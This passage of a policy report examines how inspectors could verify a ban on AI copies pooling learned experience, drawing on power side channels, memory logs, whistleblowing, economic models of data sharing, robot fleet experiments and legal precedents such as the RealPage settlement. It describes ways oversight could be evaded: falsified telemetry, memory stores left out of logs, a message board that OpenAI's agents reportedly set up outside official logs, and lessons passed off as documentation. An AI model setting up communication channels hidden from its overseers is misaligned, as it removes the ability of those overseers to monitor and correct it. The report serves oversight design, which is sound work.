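An inspector can learn more from the pattern of a chip's power use than from the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training, answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The moment when training adjusts the weights was the easiest to identify. Small adapter updates mixed into ordinary answering were the hardest. Detection rates for these were 48–88%, depending on the model, but an added rule raised them to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already report, such as temperature and memory use, and detected training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised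 cases. A company that controls its own machines could also falsify those readings unless the hardware protected them.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that records the chip's supply current during permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary answering, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a single chip running a small model. If the operator trained something during the inspector's original recording, the monitor could treat training as normal and miss it without any warning.

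Metering a whole building's power is easier than fitting a probe to every chip, but much less sensitive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the building's supply, which detected at least 96% of large training runs whose operators made no effort to hide them. The simulation treated small fine-tuning runs as part of the background, but a developer may need only a small run to pass on a month of lessons.

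All these measurements also leave out the content of the training. They will always detect training at a company that legitimately trains models every day, so the inspector still has to match that training to declared runs. Copies that share notes do no training, so measuring training would not detect the sharing.

### Logs of shared memory, and the size of a lesson

To check notes, the inspector would examine the log of each memory store. A useful log records whose session wrote each entry and whose session read it. Suppose a session at a law firm wrote an entry, and a copy working for a bank later read it. If the two count as separate learners, a simple database query will find every such case. Databases have kept such logs for decades, so a company could provide them now.

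The log has to be complete and correctly labelled. Qin and colleagues' design includes a signed audit chain, which records the agent's permitted actions in entries the agent can't write itself. The signatures help an inspector detect later changes to the log, but not a store that nobody connected to it. An inspector who read only the official memory logs would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. A company could also put a lesson in a file labelled "product documentation", which every copy of the AI is allowed to read.

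A limit on the flow of data between copies would not catch notes, because they are too small. A page of notes takes up about 3 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, as much as 333 million pages. If 10,000 copies each wrote one page a day, the total would be 30 megabytes, less than a third of the smallest in-cell update file. An alarm set at one gigabyte a day would detect an exchange of full weights but miss the fleet's notes, even if a month's worth were sent in one day.

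Checks that slow the theft of a model's weights can still let out a large volume of notes. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) recompute a model's answers to limit how much an intruder could smuggle out inside its ordinary replies. They estimate that this extends the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. That is valuable protection for the weights, but it still lets out up to about 5 gigabytes a day, enough for more than 1.6 million pages of notes.

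### Asking the staff

Many secret arrangements would be easier to learn about from an employee than from a log. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. They suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has told the inspector, so that staff can spot false statements. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for the employer to keep staff away from inspectors. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also help.

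Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, makes similar proposals for a government-run AI project in the United States. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. The law would also protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. The existing provision, which she wants to widen, requires a "substantial and specific danger". An engineer who noticed session data in a training set might struggle to meet that standard, and perhaps the proposed one too, so a ban on pooling would need to protect reports of the violation itself.

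How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation. If 50 people know about a nightly merge and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only three people know about a hidden file of notes they maintain, the same 2% chance each gives a total of 6%. In practice, decisions to report aren't independent, because loyalty and fear spread through a team, but the difference is large enough to matter. Baker and colleagues also doubt that methods relying on staff would detect small-scale violations.

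### Which routes can an inspector check?

The table applies these checks to the six routes by which copies can pool experience. It assumes the inspector has full access to the company's premises and systems.

| Route | What an inspector can check now | What new hardware could add | What depends on honest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on logs | Whether logs appear in the declared data; whether sampled intervals replay correctly | A signed record of every training run | The origin of rewritten data; small additions |
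| Reinforcement learning on live use | Whether the served weights keep changing | A signed record of each update | Which sessions produced the rewards |
| Merging weights or adapters | Whether the served weights and update files match approved ones | A record of every set of weights the chips load | What each discarded update had learned |
| Shared memory | Who wrote and read each logged note; whether sampled answers fit the disclosed context | Detection of stores missing from the logs | Who first learned the lesson in a note |
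| Distillation and synthetic data | The declared teacher's outputs | A record linking the outputs to a particular teacher | What the teacher had learned, and from whom |
| People who read logs | Changes to prompts and tools; staff accounts | Very little | Why someone made a change |

Verification is easiest when nothing is supposed to change, because a single mismatch in the weights then reveals a possible violation. It is much harder when retraining is permitted, because the weights will differ legitimately and the inspector has to establish where the lessons came from. Better hardware would make it harder to hide a file or a training run, but an engineer could still type in a lesson from someone else's session and call it general knowledge. In that case, the inspector's best evidence might be testimony from another engineer.

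### What inspection exposes

The most informative checks are also the most intrusive. Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to hand over its training data, weights and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. A rival state might not admit an inspector on those terms. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on computers that both sides trust and that are cut off from outside networks. Baker and colleagues describe a setup in which the inspector would supply and run the machines, while the company would control the room and check what leaves it. If only a pass or fail result leaves the room, it can reveal little about the company's secrets.

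Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory remove the need for a shared room. They let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or weights. For now they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and an answer normally takes one pass per token. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, proofs of training are much harder still, and researchers are only beginning to build prototypes.

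Inspection could also expose users' secrets. To recompute an answer, the inspector needs the conversation that led to it, which may include medical details or a client's legal problems. To trace a note, the inspector may have to read the session it came from. Random sampling limits the exposure, since a few hundred answers can represent millions, and a program in a sealed environment could read the material instead of a person. But the company would have to keep prompts, seeds and notes long enough for the inspector to choose a sample, even when a user had asked it to delete a conversation.

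Power readings avoid most of this because they don't include anyone's words, but they can't show whose experience a model is learning from. Federated averaging also protects users' text, but an inspector who arrived the day after a merge might find only the merged weights.

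## How much does a developer gain from pooled learning?

A developer gains a lot from pooling when each customer has little relevant experience of its own, and much less when customers have plenty. No AI company appears to have published a comparison of pooled learning with equally good local learning in a commercial language model. The best available evidence comes from economic theory, robot experiments and a few company statements.

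### Learning within and across customers

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms whose products improve with customer data. In across-user learning (pooling, in this report's terms), each customer's data improve the product for everyone, as when drivers' movements help Google Maps predict traffic. In within-user learning (local learning), the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a Nest thermostat learns one household's habits.

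In the across-user version of the model, a product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. Here s is its value without any learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served the market, and f is its learning curve. The firms compete on price in every period and may sell at a loss to get data. If δ is the weight a firm gives to the next period relative to this one, the market goes to the firm with the higher value of

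s + (1 − δ)·[f(N) + δ·f(N+1) + δ²·f(N+2) + …]

Suppose two products differ only in what they have learned. The incumbent's learning is worth 10 and has stopped growing. The entrant's is worth 4, but with customers it would rise to 8, then 12, then stay at 16. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the incumbent scores 10 and the entrant about 13.8, so the entrant sells at a loss for a while and takes the market. If δ is 0.5, the entrant scores 7.5 and the incumbent keeps its customers. A patient rival that can eventually learn more can therefore sometimes overcome a lead in data.

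The condition for winning is the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more from across-user learning. When learning is pooled across users, one customer who leaves barely affects what either firm knows. When learning is within-user, a customer who tries the rival also teaches it, and so has a better alternative next time. The winner has to charge less to keep customers from trying the rival.

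Within-user learning still protects the winner, because a customer who leaves has to start again with a product that has no data on them. When a product also learns across users, customers have to guess which product others will choose, since they will benefit from those people's data and may find it hard to leave later. Hagiu and Wright think this probably helps Google keep its lead in search, even though switching to Bing is free.

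A ban on pooling would remove the gains from learning across users but leave the switching costs. The model uses the same curve for learning across users and learning from a single user, but in practice a developer with a million customers can learn far more from all of them than from any one. The leading developer would therefore lose some quality and some of its power to charge for quality.

### The value of data that many can use at once

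Economists call data nonrival because any number of firms can train on the same images without using them up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. A hospital network could train it on its own patients' images, or every developer could train on images from the whole country. Wider use would take nothing away from the first hospital network, and doctors everywhere would get a better program. Hospitals could even do this by federated averaging, without handing over the images. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how large the improvement would be.

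To estimate the value of sharing across an economy, Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm's output is

Y = D^η · L

where D is the data it can use, L is its labour, and η measures how much data matter. They set η at 0.06. In their numerical example, a law against selling data between firms reduces welfare to 40% of the best achievable level.

That result depends on a very large difference in the amount of data. The best arrangement in the example has about 100,000 firms, each sharing 56% of its data, so a firm can use roughly 56,000 times as much data for the same output as it could alone. Because more output also generates more data, the effective exponent on data is η/(1 − η), or about 0.064. Sharing therefore raises consumption by a factor of 56,000^0.064, or about 2, and faster growth accounts for most of the remaining difference in welfare.

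Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration, not as an estimate for the real economy. The law they consider also differs from a ban on pooling, because each firm could still learn from all its own customers. But the example shows how even a weak return to data can add up when the data come from a very large number of sources.

### A worked learning curve

In many machine-learning tasks, error falls as a power of the amount of experience:

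error = c · n^(−β)

Here n is the amount of experience, c is a constant, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. If β is 0.2, a thousand times more experience multiplies the error by 1,000^(−0.2), which is about 0.25. An error rate of 8% would fall to 2%.

The gain depends heavily on the exponent. Jones and Tonetti fitted this curve to published image-recognition results and got exponents from 0.033 to 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. They also cite estimates of 0.07 to 0.35 for tasks including speech recognition and translation.

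| Exponent β | Error left after 10 times more experience | Error left after 1,000 times more | Experience needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 93% | 80% | 1.3 billion times more |
| 0.082 | 83% | 57% | 4,700 times more |
| 0.2 | 63% | 25% | 32 times more |
| 0.35 | 45% | 9% | 7 times more |

A modest fall in an agent's error rate can greatly increase the share of long tasks it completes. If a task requires 100 correct steps and the agent fails each step independently 1% of the time, it finishes 37% of its tasks. Reducing the failure rate to 0.25% raises that to 78%.

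The curve also assumes that all experience is equally relevant. Suppose you and 999 other customers each use a model for a month, and each of their months teaches the model only 1% as much about your work as yours does. The pooled model then learns as much about your work in one month as a model that learned only from you would learn in about 11 months (1 + 999 × 0.01). At β = 0.2, pooling cuts the error by 38%, compared with 75% if all the experience were equally relevant.

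Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts by Bajari and colleagues, which suggests that the relevance of data can matter a great deal. Forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on that product, but data on more products in the same category hardly helped. If an AI's work for different customers is like Amazon's sales of different products, most of the gain will come from local learning.

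### Measured gains from pooling

Robots provide the clearest measurements. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots of one type first learned five tasks with human help. They then practised on their own while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the equipment. A central system trained a shared model for each task on the successful attempts, giving extra weight to moments that resembled those leading up to a failure. To test each model, two robots that had contributed no data made a total of 120 attempts.

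The hardest task to scale was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which took two to three minutes. The starting model succeeded 79.2% of the time. The success rate was 86.7% after practice by 16 robots and 98.3% after practice by 96. Each robot practised for the same time in both cases, so the larger fleet supplied about six times as much experience. Failures fell from 16 in 120 with the smaller fleet to 2 in 120 with the larger one, which would imply an exponent of about 1.2. That is much steeper than anything in the table, but two failures are too few to establish the slope.

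The 96 robots practised for a total of 660 robot-hours in one day, which would take one robot more than 80 days at eight hours a day. No robot in the experiment practised alone for that long, so the results don't separate the effect of having varied robots from the effect of more practice. A single-robot method scored 12.3 percentage points lower on average across the five tasks. But it used a different algorithm, had much less experience and was tested on unfamiliar robots, whereas a local learner would normally keep working on the robot it had practised with.

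Pooling sometimes made the robots worse at their tasks. With eight robots, the shared model fell below its starting level on two tasks, perhaps because eight robots were too few to have found a way past every kind of failure. With 16 robots, the phone-packing model scored only 64.2% when the system sampled the pool evenly instead of concentrating on past failures. In this test, how the developer selected experience mattered more than increasing the number of robots from 16 to 96.

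Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model on the pooled experience of sixteen robots practising eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The model's average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of practice, with people occasionally correcting the robots.

An older project shows that when contributors have unequal amounts of data, those with little can benefit from pooling. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) collected 60 datasets from 34 robotics laboratories and trained shared models on data from nine kinds of robot arm. In five settings with small datasets, the shared model did better than the laboratories' own models in four, and its average success rate across all five was 50% higher.

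The same model did worse at Google's laboratory, which already had a large dataset. A network trained only on Google's data succeeded in 92% of attempts, while one of the same size trained on everyone's data succeeded in 73%. A model more than a thousand times larger, also trained on the pooled data, succeeded in 91%. The larger model also gained skills that Google's own data lacked. On tasks that appeared only in data from a different robot, Google's robot succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model of equal size trained without the other laboratories' data. When O'Neill and colleagues left out the dataset that contained those tasks, the rate fell to 42.8%.

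This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that shared memory mainly fills gaps in users' own experience. A large customer with years of records therefore has less to gain from pooling than a small one.

Evidence from commercial language models is thinner. GitHub reported in 2026 that training its Copilot coding assistant on Microsoft employees' use had brought "meaningful improvements", including users accepting a larger share of its suggestions in several programming languages. It gave no figures, and made the claim while asking users to let it train on their sessions. Cursor published figures for its live training but had no locally trained version to compare against.

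### How pooling could change the business

In his 2026 predictions, Patel assumes that models will soon learn much of what they know from use. If they do, he expects a lead to become more valuable, because the best model attracts more users and harder work, and the better experience this provides improves the model further. This is Hagiu and Wright's across-user effect.

Patel also expects developers to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. In his scenario, a developer that waited that long would lose four months of learning, and a rival that released a weaker model in February could catch up.

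The learning curve suggests that the delay matters less as time passes. Suppose two developers have equally good models and equally many users, but one releases four months later. When the later model has been in use for eight months and the earlier one for twelve, the earlier model's error is about 8% lower at β = 0.2. A developer with ten times as many users would have an error 37% lower after the same time in use. An early release is therefore most valuable if it wins customers who stay. That still puts pressure on developers to shorten testing before release.

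Customers could also face pressure to let developers train on their sessions. Patel predicts that developers will subsidise those who agree, especially for difficult and valuable work, much as Google gives away search. Developers may also deny their best models to companies that refuse. A ban on pooling would remove the main reason for such terms, because one customer's sessions could no longer improve the product for others.

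Patel's argument about lock-in would still apply under a ban. He compares changing AI providers to firing an employee who has spent months learning about the company, then training a replacement from scratch. Local learning alone is enough to make switching this hard. A developer that could not pool learning might even put more effort into local learning, since it would be the only kind the developer could still use to keep customers.

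### The cost of separate weights

Local learning can be expensive for small customers. To produce each new token, a server has to read the model's weights from memory. One reading can serve thousands of conversations that use the same weights, but a customer with its own version of the weights has to pay for the whole reading.

Patel estimates that a server running a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous outputs to make full use of its hardware. A company with 240 employees could reach that number if each employee kept ten agents constantly busy. One person using a private set of weights for a single conversation might pay more than 100 times as much for the same computation, for example over $2,000 a month instead of $20.

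This would make pooling attractive for a developer with many small customers, and a ban would hurt those customers most. But Patel's estimate applies only if learning about a customer requires changing all the weights. If an adapter is enough, customers can share the main weights and each add a small file. Notes avoid the problem altogether, though Patel doubts that they can carry every skill. The 100-fold penalty for local learning is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

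### What could make the gain smaller

Pooled experience needs a lot of work before it is useful. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in their one-day run, and people had to judge every one. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, notes that fully automatic learning from customers is very rare, and that companies keep paying to collect, clean and secure the data. Forgetting also makes every update to the weights harder, whether pooled or local.

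Screening out poisoned data also reduces the gain, because strict filters discard some of the rare discoveries that make a large fleet valuable. Even without poisoning, agents' mistakes can outweigh the benefits of sharing, as they did when Hu and colleagues' web agents learned from their own attempts.

Developers may also be able to get much of the same improvement without customers' sessions. GitHub, for example, built a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It first trained the model on finished code changes, but the model did worse than an ordinary language model because finished changes don't show how people edit. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. A small, carefully chosen set of sessions produced better models than a larger, less selective set. Later versions also learned from a larger model's outputs and from an automatic grader that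 judged suggested edits. This suggests that realistic data can be essential but don't necessarily have to come from millions of customers. If volunteers worked without an AI assistant, recordings of their work would not be any copy's experience, so a ban on pooling would not have to cover them.

Substitutes can become good enough to remove the advantage. Hagiu and Wright, in an article for the consultancy Oxera (2021), say this has largely happened in speech recognition, where better AI and public datasets have greatly reduced the need for customers' recordings. Simulated tasks should work well for programming too, because a computer can run the code and check the result. They will probably work less well in jobs where success depends on how a particular client or patient responds months later.

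Many business customers don't want to contribute. A law firm that teaches a shared model how it negotiates may be helping its competitors. GitHub leaves its business and enterprise customers out of the training programme, and Hagiu points out that OpenAI and others already sell customised models that keep what they learn with the customer. At least for now, this pressure from customers is the opposite of what Patel predicts. If customers with 90% of the useful experience refused to share it, the pool would be a tenth of its potential size. At β = 0.2, the model's error would be 58% higher than if everyone took part.

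Local learning could meet much of the remaining demand. In Hu and colleagues' web experiment with Qwen, a user's own memory provided 60% of the total improvement, even though the test used websites that were new to each user. The main weakness of local learning is that a new customer starts with no experience for the model to learn from, whereas the pool already holds other customers' experience.

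## What has happened to existing limits on pooled learning?

No existing law or contract appears to limit pooling in order to keep an AI within human bounds. The closest precedents restrict some of the same data flows to make landlords compete, keep medical software safe, or keep customers' work confidential. Most still allow a good deal of pooling, and the most detailed is too new to have much of a record.

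### RealPage's rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and estimates that it has at least 80% of the US market. The complaint printed in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) describes how landlords sent the company private data every night, including the rents tenants actually paid, applications and future vacancies. RealPage combined the data, trained its models on it and used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. RealPage told prospective clients that access to competitors' data could help them outperform those competitors by 2–7%.

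The department argued that this let landlords raise rents together instead of competing. It sued in August 2024 and filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for running RealPage's software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use private data from a property with a different owner. RealPage may train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. A database copy that is at least 16 months old counts as free of active leases. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that most leases last 12 months and only about 7% run longer, so 16 months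 excludes nearly all active leases.

Other limits make the training data less useful for coordinating local rents. RealPage's three current models must not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and other models trained on the private data must not distinguish between areas within the country. Only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer, is allowed to learn from other owners' rents. RealPage had 180 days to retrain any model that didn't comply.

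An age limit suits rents because a year-old rent is a poor guide to what a competitor will charge next week. A skill learned a year ago, however, may be as useful as ever. With a 12-month delay, a model shared by 10,000 copies would learn nothing from them for the first year, then gain a forty-year career's worth of experience every working day.

The judgment also had to define a single learner. It defined one as an owner, counting together all properties that one person or company directly or indirectly controls, however many there are. Competition law has little reason to stop a company from learning from its own business. For human-bounded AI, this definition has the same weakness as treating a retail chain with 50,000 employees as one customer.

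New buildings get an exception. If a building lacks two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may borrow data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area, but it may not use the same data for different owners within one area. The exception allows some pooling where owners have the least relevant data of their own.

#### The monitor

A monitor checks RealPage's compliance with the judgment for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The government chooses the monitor, the court approves them and RealPage pays them. The monitor can inspect the software's code, obtain documents showing how the models are trained, and interview staff, whom RealPage may not punish for talking. Each year, RealPage's general counsel must certify under penalty of perjury that the company has followed the data rules. The judgment lasts seven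 years, though the government can end it after four.

These powers cover much of what an inspector inside an AI company would need. But the monitor's reports are confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure, so the public may never learn how well the rule worked. No findings appear to be public so far.

#### Possible loopholes

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) points out that the settlement limits what RealPage does with private data but lets it keep collecting the data from customers. It also says a landlord can get around the rule on recommendations by finding out competitors' private figures and typing them into the software. The judgment bars RealPage from training on those figures or showing them to other landlords, but doesn't clearly bar it from using them to recommend that landlord's own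 rents. A ban on pooling would have the same gap if engineers could type in other people's lessons.

The judgment is also unclear about whose data it restricts. It restricts data from properties whose owner differs from that of "a Subject Property", which it defines as a property for which the software recommends rents. If "a Subject Property" means the single building being priced, every other owner's data is off limits. If it means any building that uses the software, the restriction might cover only data from owners who don't use it, and customers could go on learning from one another. The institute thinks other parts of the text favour the strict reading. The Department of Justice's explanation does too, since it describes recommendations based only on an owner's private data and public information.

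The institute still wants clearer wording because the department considered its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster unambiguous but had to ask a court in 2020 to clarify and strengthen the terms.

Even a clear rule might not stop coordinated pricing. RealPage can combine year-old private data with current public listings, and the institute doubts that the age limit will make much difference to models that can do this. The software could also recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city without using any private data. Landlords who expected their competitors to get the same advice could then safely raise rents by 10%.

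The Department of Justice received eight public comments and stood by the settlement, according to its *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026).

#### Did the settlement change much?

RealPage paid no financial penalty under the federal settlement and can keep selling the product (Real Estate News, 2026). One of its lawyers denied wrongdoing in a company statement and thanked the department for blessing RealPage's "prior and planned product changes". If RealPage had already planned most of the changes, the settlement is weak evidence that an order can stop pooling that a company wants to continue.

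Lawsuits by renters were more expensive. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court has approved nearly $360 million in settlements of class actions over the software. The federal deal doesn't end the states' cases. WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina's was continuing, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves them nothing to pursue.

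The Department of Justice has since negotiated stricter terms with some landlords. Under its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a property manager, the company's own pricing software may not combine rents, discounts or occupancy figures from buildings with different owners, in training or in use. This applies to old data too. But another clause lets Willow Bridge use any product that meets the looser RealPage terms, so it can avoid the stricter rule by switching software.

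The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a settlement with another manager, Pinnacle, that makes the customer responsible for checking its supplier. If Pinnacle uses another company's pricing software, the supplier must certify that the product meets the limits on competitors' data, both in training and in use. Without a valid certificate, Pinnacle must accept a monitor. A ban on AI pooling could similarly require a bank to obtain a certificate that its AI supplier had not trained the model on other customers' sessions, though the certificate would be only as reliable as the supplier's records.

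### Medical AI that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some learning in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that comply with it without applying again.

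The manufacturer has to state whether an update will go to every device, which the FDA calls a global change, or differ between devices, which it calls a local change. For example, one hospital's copy of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might adjust to that hospital's scanner, which would be a local change. The manufacturer might instead make a global change by retraining the program on scans from all its customers and sending every hospital the new version. This is pooling, but a global change can also come from a dataset that the manufacturer bought, in which case no copy has learned from another.

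The FDA can authorise either kind of change, so the guidance distinguishes between them without forbidding pooling. If anything, a global change is easier to test than a different program at each hospital. Drexler made the same argument about self-driving cars.

The manufacturer must document each change, and the FDA can inspect its records. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application, and a company that skips it may be selling an illegal device. The system is workable because the program has a narrow purpose, so the plan can specify how many bleeds the program must find and how many false alarms it may raise. A developer whose chatbot learns from lawyers, programmers and nurses at once couldn't describe the results in advance in nearly as much detail.

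### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and lending. Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must design them to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operations. For example, a hiring tool that learned from employers' decisions might become more likely to recommend the kinds of candidate it had recommended before.

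When someone substantially modifies a system, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

Neither article distinguishes between learning from one customer and learning from all of them. A provider could let its hiring tool learn from every employer that used it, as long as it had planned for the changes, controlled the feedback loops and complied with other laws, such as privacy laws. There has also been little time to see how the articles work. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027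 for uses such as hiring.

The Act treats general-purpose models separately and uses training computation to help identify the most powerful ones. California's SB 53 also uses a computation threshold. Wilf-Townsend argues that such thresholds become less reliable if models gain abilities through use, because a regulator can no longer judge a model by how its developer first trained it. Responsibility could also become harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. Pooling would complicate this further, since the harmful lesson could have come from another insurance agent's customers.

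### GitHub and Anthropic change their terms

AI companies themselves limit pooled learning when they promise not to train on customers' sessions. These promises resemble a rule about where the data comes from. Companies have changed them more readily for individuals than for businesses.

GitHub previously told individual Copilot subscribers that it would not use their data to train AI models, and it offered no setting to change this. In March 2026, it announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from April 24 it would train on interactions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. The data include users' prompts, Copilot's suggestions and the surrounding code. GitHub may share them with Microsoft, its parent company, for AI development, but not with outside model providers for their own training.

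Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement didn't have to refuse again. If someone opts out later, GitHub promises to stop collecting their data only "from that point forward". It doesn't promise to remove what its models have already learned.

Code in private repositories gets partial protection. GitHub doesn't train on the stored files, but it may train on parts that Copilot processes while someone works on them. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports complaints that the opt-out setting covers a whole account and can't be changed for a single repository. A programmer therefore can't contribute a hobby project while withholding a client's code. Some users asked for a discount for helping to improve a product that GitHub sells.

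The programme excluded Business and Enterprise customers. GitHub says their data protection agreements still apply and that it won't use their data for AI training. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts were also exempt, according to heise online.

Anthropic had made a similar change in 2025. Until then, it had generally not trained its Claude models on consumers' chats, except for feedback they submitted and material flagged for safety review. In August 2025 it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. The switch on the consent screen was set to yes by default. To keep using Claude, existing users had to choose by October 8. Anthropic keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for most other chats. The change didn't apply to business products such as Claude for Work, or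 to companies that use the models through Anthropic's programming interface.

When GitHub changed its policy the following March, it pointed to similar terms at Anthropic, Microsoft and the software company JetBrains, heise online reports. Each company that changes its default makes it easier for the next one to present its change as normal practice.

### Broken promises and deleted models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has acted against companies that kept or used data after promising not to. One was Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. Everalbum told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users, and for a time they couldn't turn it off. The company also extracted millions of faces from users' photos to help train face recognition technology.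 It said it would delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them.

The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what its models had learned.

In 2023, the FTC and the Department of Justice alleged that Amazon had kept recordings of children talking to its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely by default, and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. The recordings were useful for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, to delete certain data, and not to create or improve models with data that customers had asked it to delete. Unlike the Everalbum order, which required the company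 to destroy its models, this one mainly restricted Amazon's future conduct.

An order to delete or retrain a model would be an obvious penalty for illegal pooling, and the RealPage judgment included a duty to retrain. Retraining is fairly easy for RealPage's type of model, however. The judgment's definition of training mentions random forests, which are collections of simple decision trees and far easier to rebuild than a large language model. A developer that updates its model every five hours would have released more than 1,700 versions in the year after an illegal session entered the training data, each building on the last. To reliably remove what the model learned from that session, the developer would have to go back to the version before it and repeat a year of training without the illegal data. A court might hesitate to order this for a product that millions of people use every day.

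### What makes a limit last?

| Limit | What it restricts | Who checks | Pooling that remains legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment | Other owners' private data when recommending rents, and newer data in training | A court-appointed monitor | Training on older data; all learning within one owner's properties |
| FDA change plans | Significant changes outside the authorised plan | The manufacturer, subject to FDA inspection | Updates to all devices that follow the plan |
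| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned substantial changes and harmful feedback loops | Often the provider itself, overseen by national authorities | Planned learning across customers |
| No-training promises to businesses | Training shared models on those customers' sessions | The customer, through its contract | Training on everyone else's sessions |
| Consumer opt-outs | Training on the sessions of users who refuse | Mostly the company | Training on the sessions of everyone who doesn't refuse |
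| FTC orders | Data and models that a company obtained or kept improperly | The FTC and the courts | Training on data collected with valid consent |

Limits may last where customers can leave or a regulator inspects, and fail where consent depends on a default setting. The GitHub and Anthropic cases fit this pattern at first sight, because both companies changed the terms for individuals but not for businesses.

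Businesses probably keep better terms than individual users because they have trade secrets to protect, lawyers to read the contract, and a signed agreement that the supplier can't rewrite by changing a default. If so, a limit's survival depends largely on whether the supplier can change it without the customer's agreement. The freedom to leave doesn't explain the difference very well, since a programmer can cancel a Copilot subscription in minutes, while a bank might need months to replace it for thousands of employees.

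Customers also can't leave over a broken promise unless they know about it. Everalbum's users couldn't see their faces in its training data, and parents couldn't see the transcripts that Amazon had kept. Likewise, a business that suspected a supplier of training on its sessions would face all the difficulties of an outside audit, so the lack of known breaches is only modest evidence that suppliers have kept their promises. The FTC's cases have the opposite bias, because they include only companies that got caught.

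There is also little evidence that inspection preserves limits. RealPage's monitor was added recently, and the government had trouble with the Ticketmaster settlement for a decade. The FDA has shown that a regulator can supervise changes to AI, but it checks that updates are safe and has no rule against pooling to enforce.

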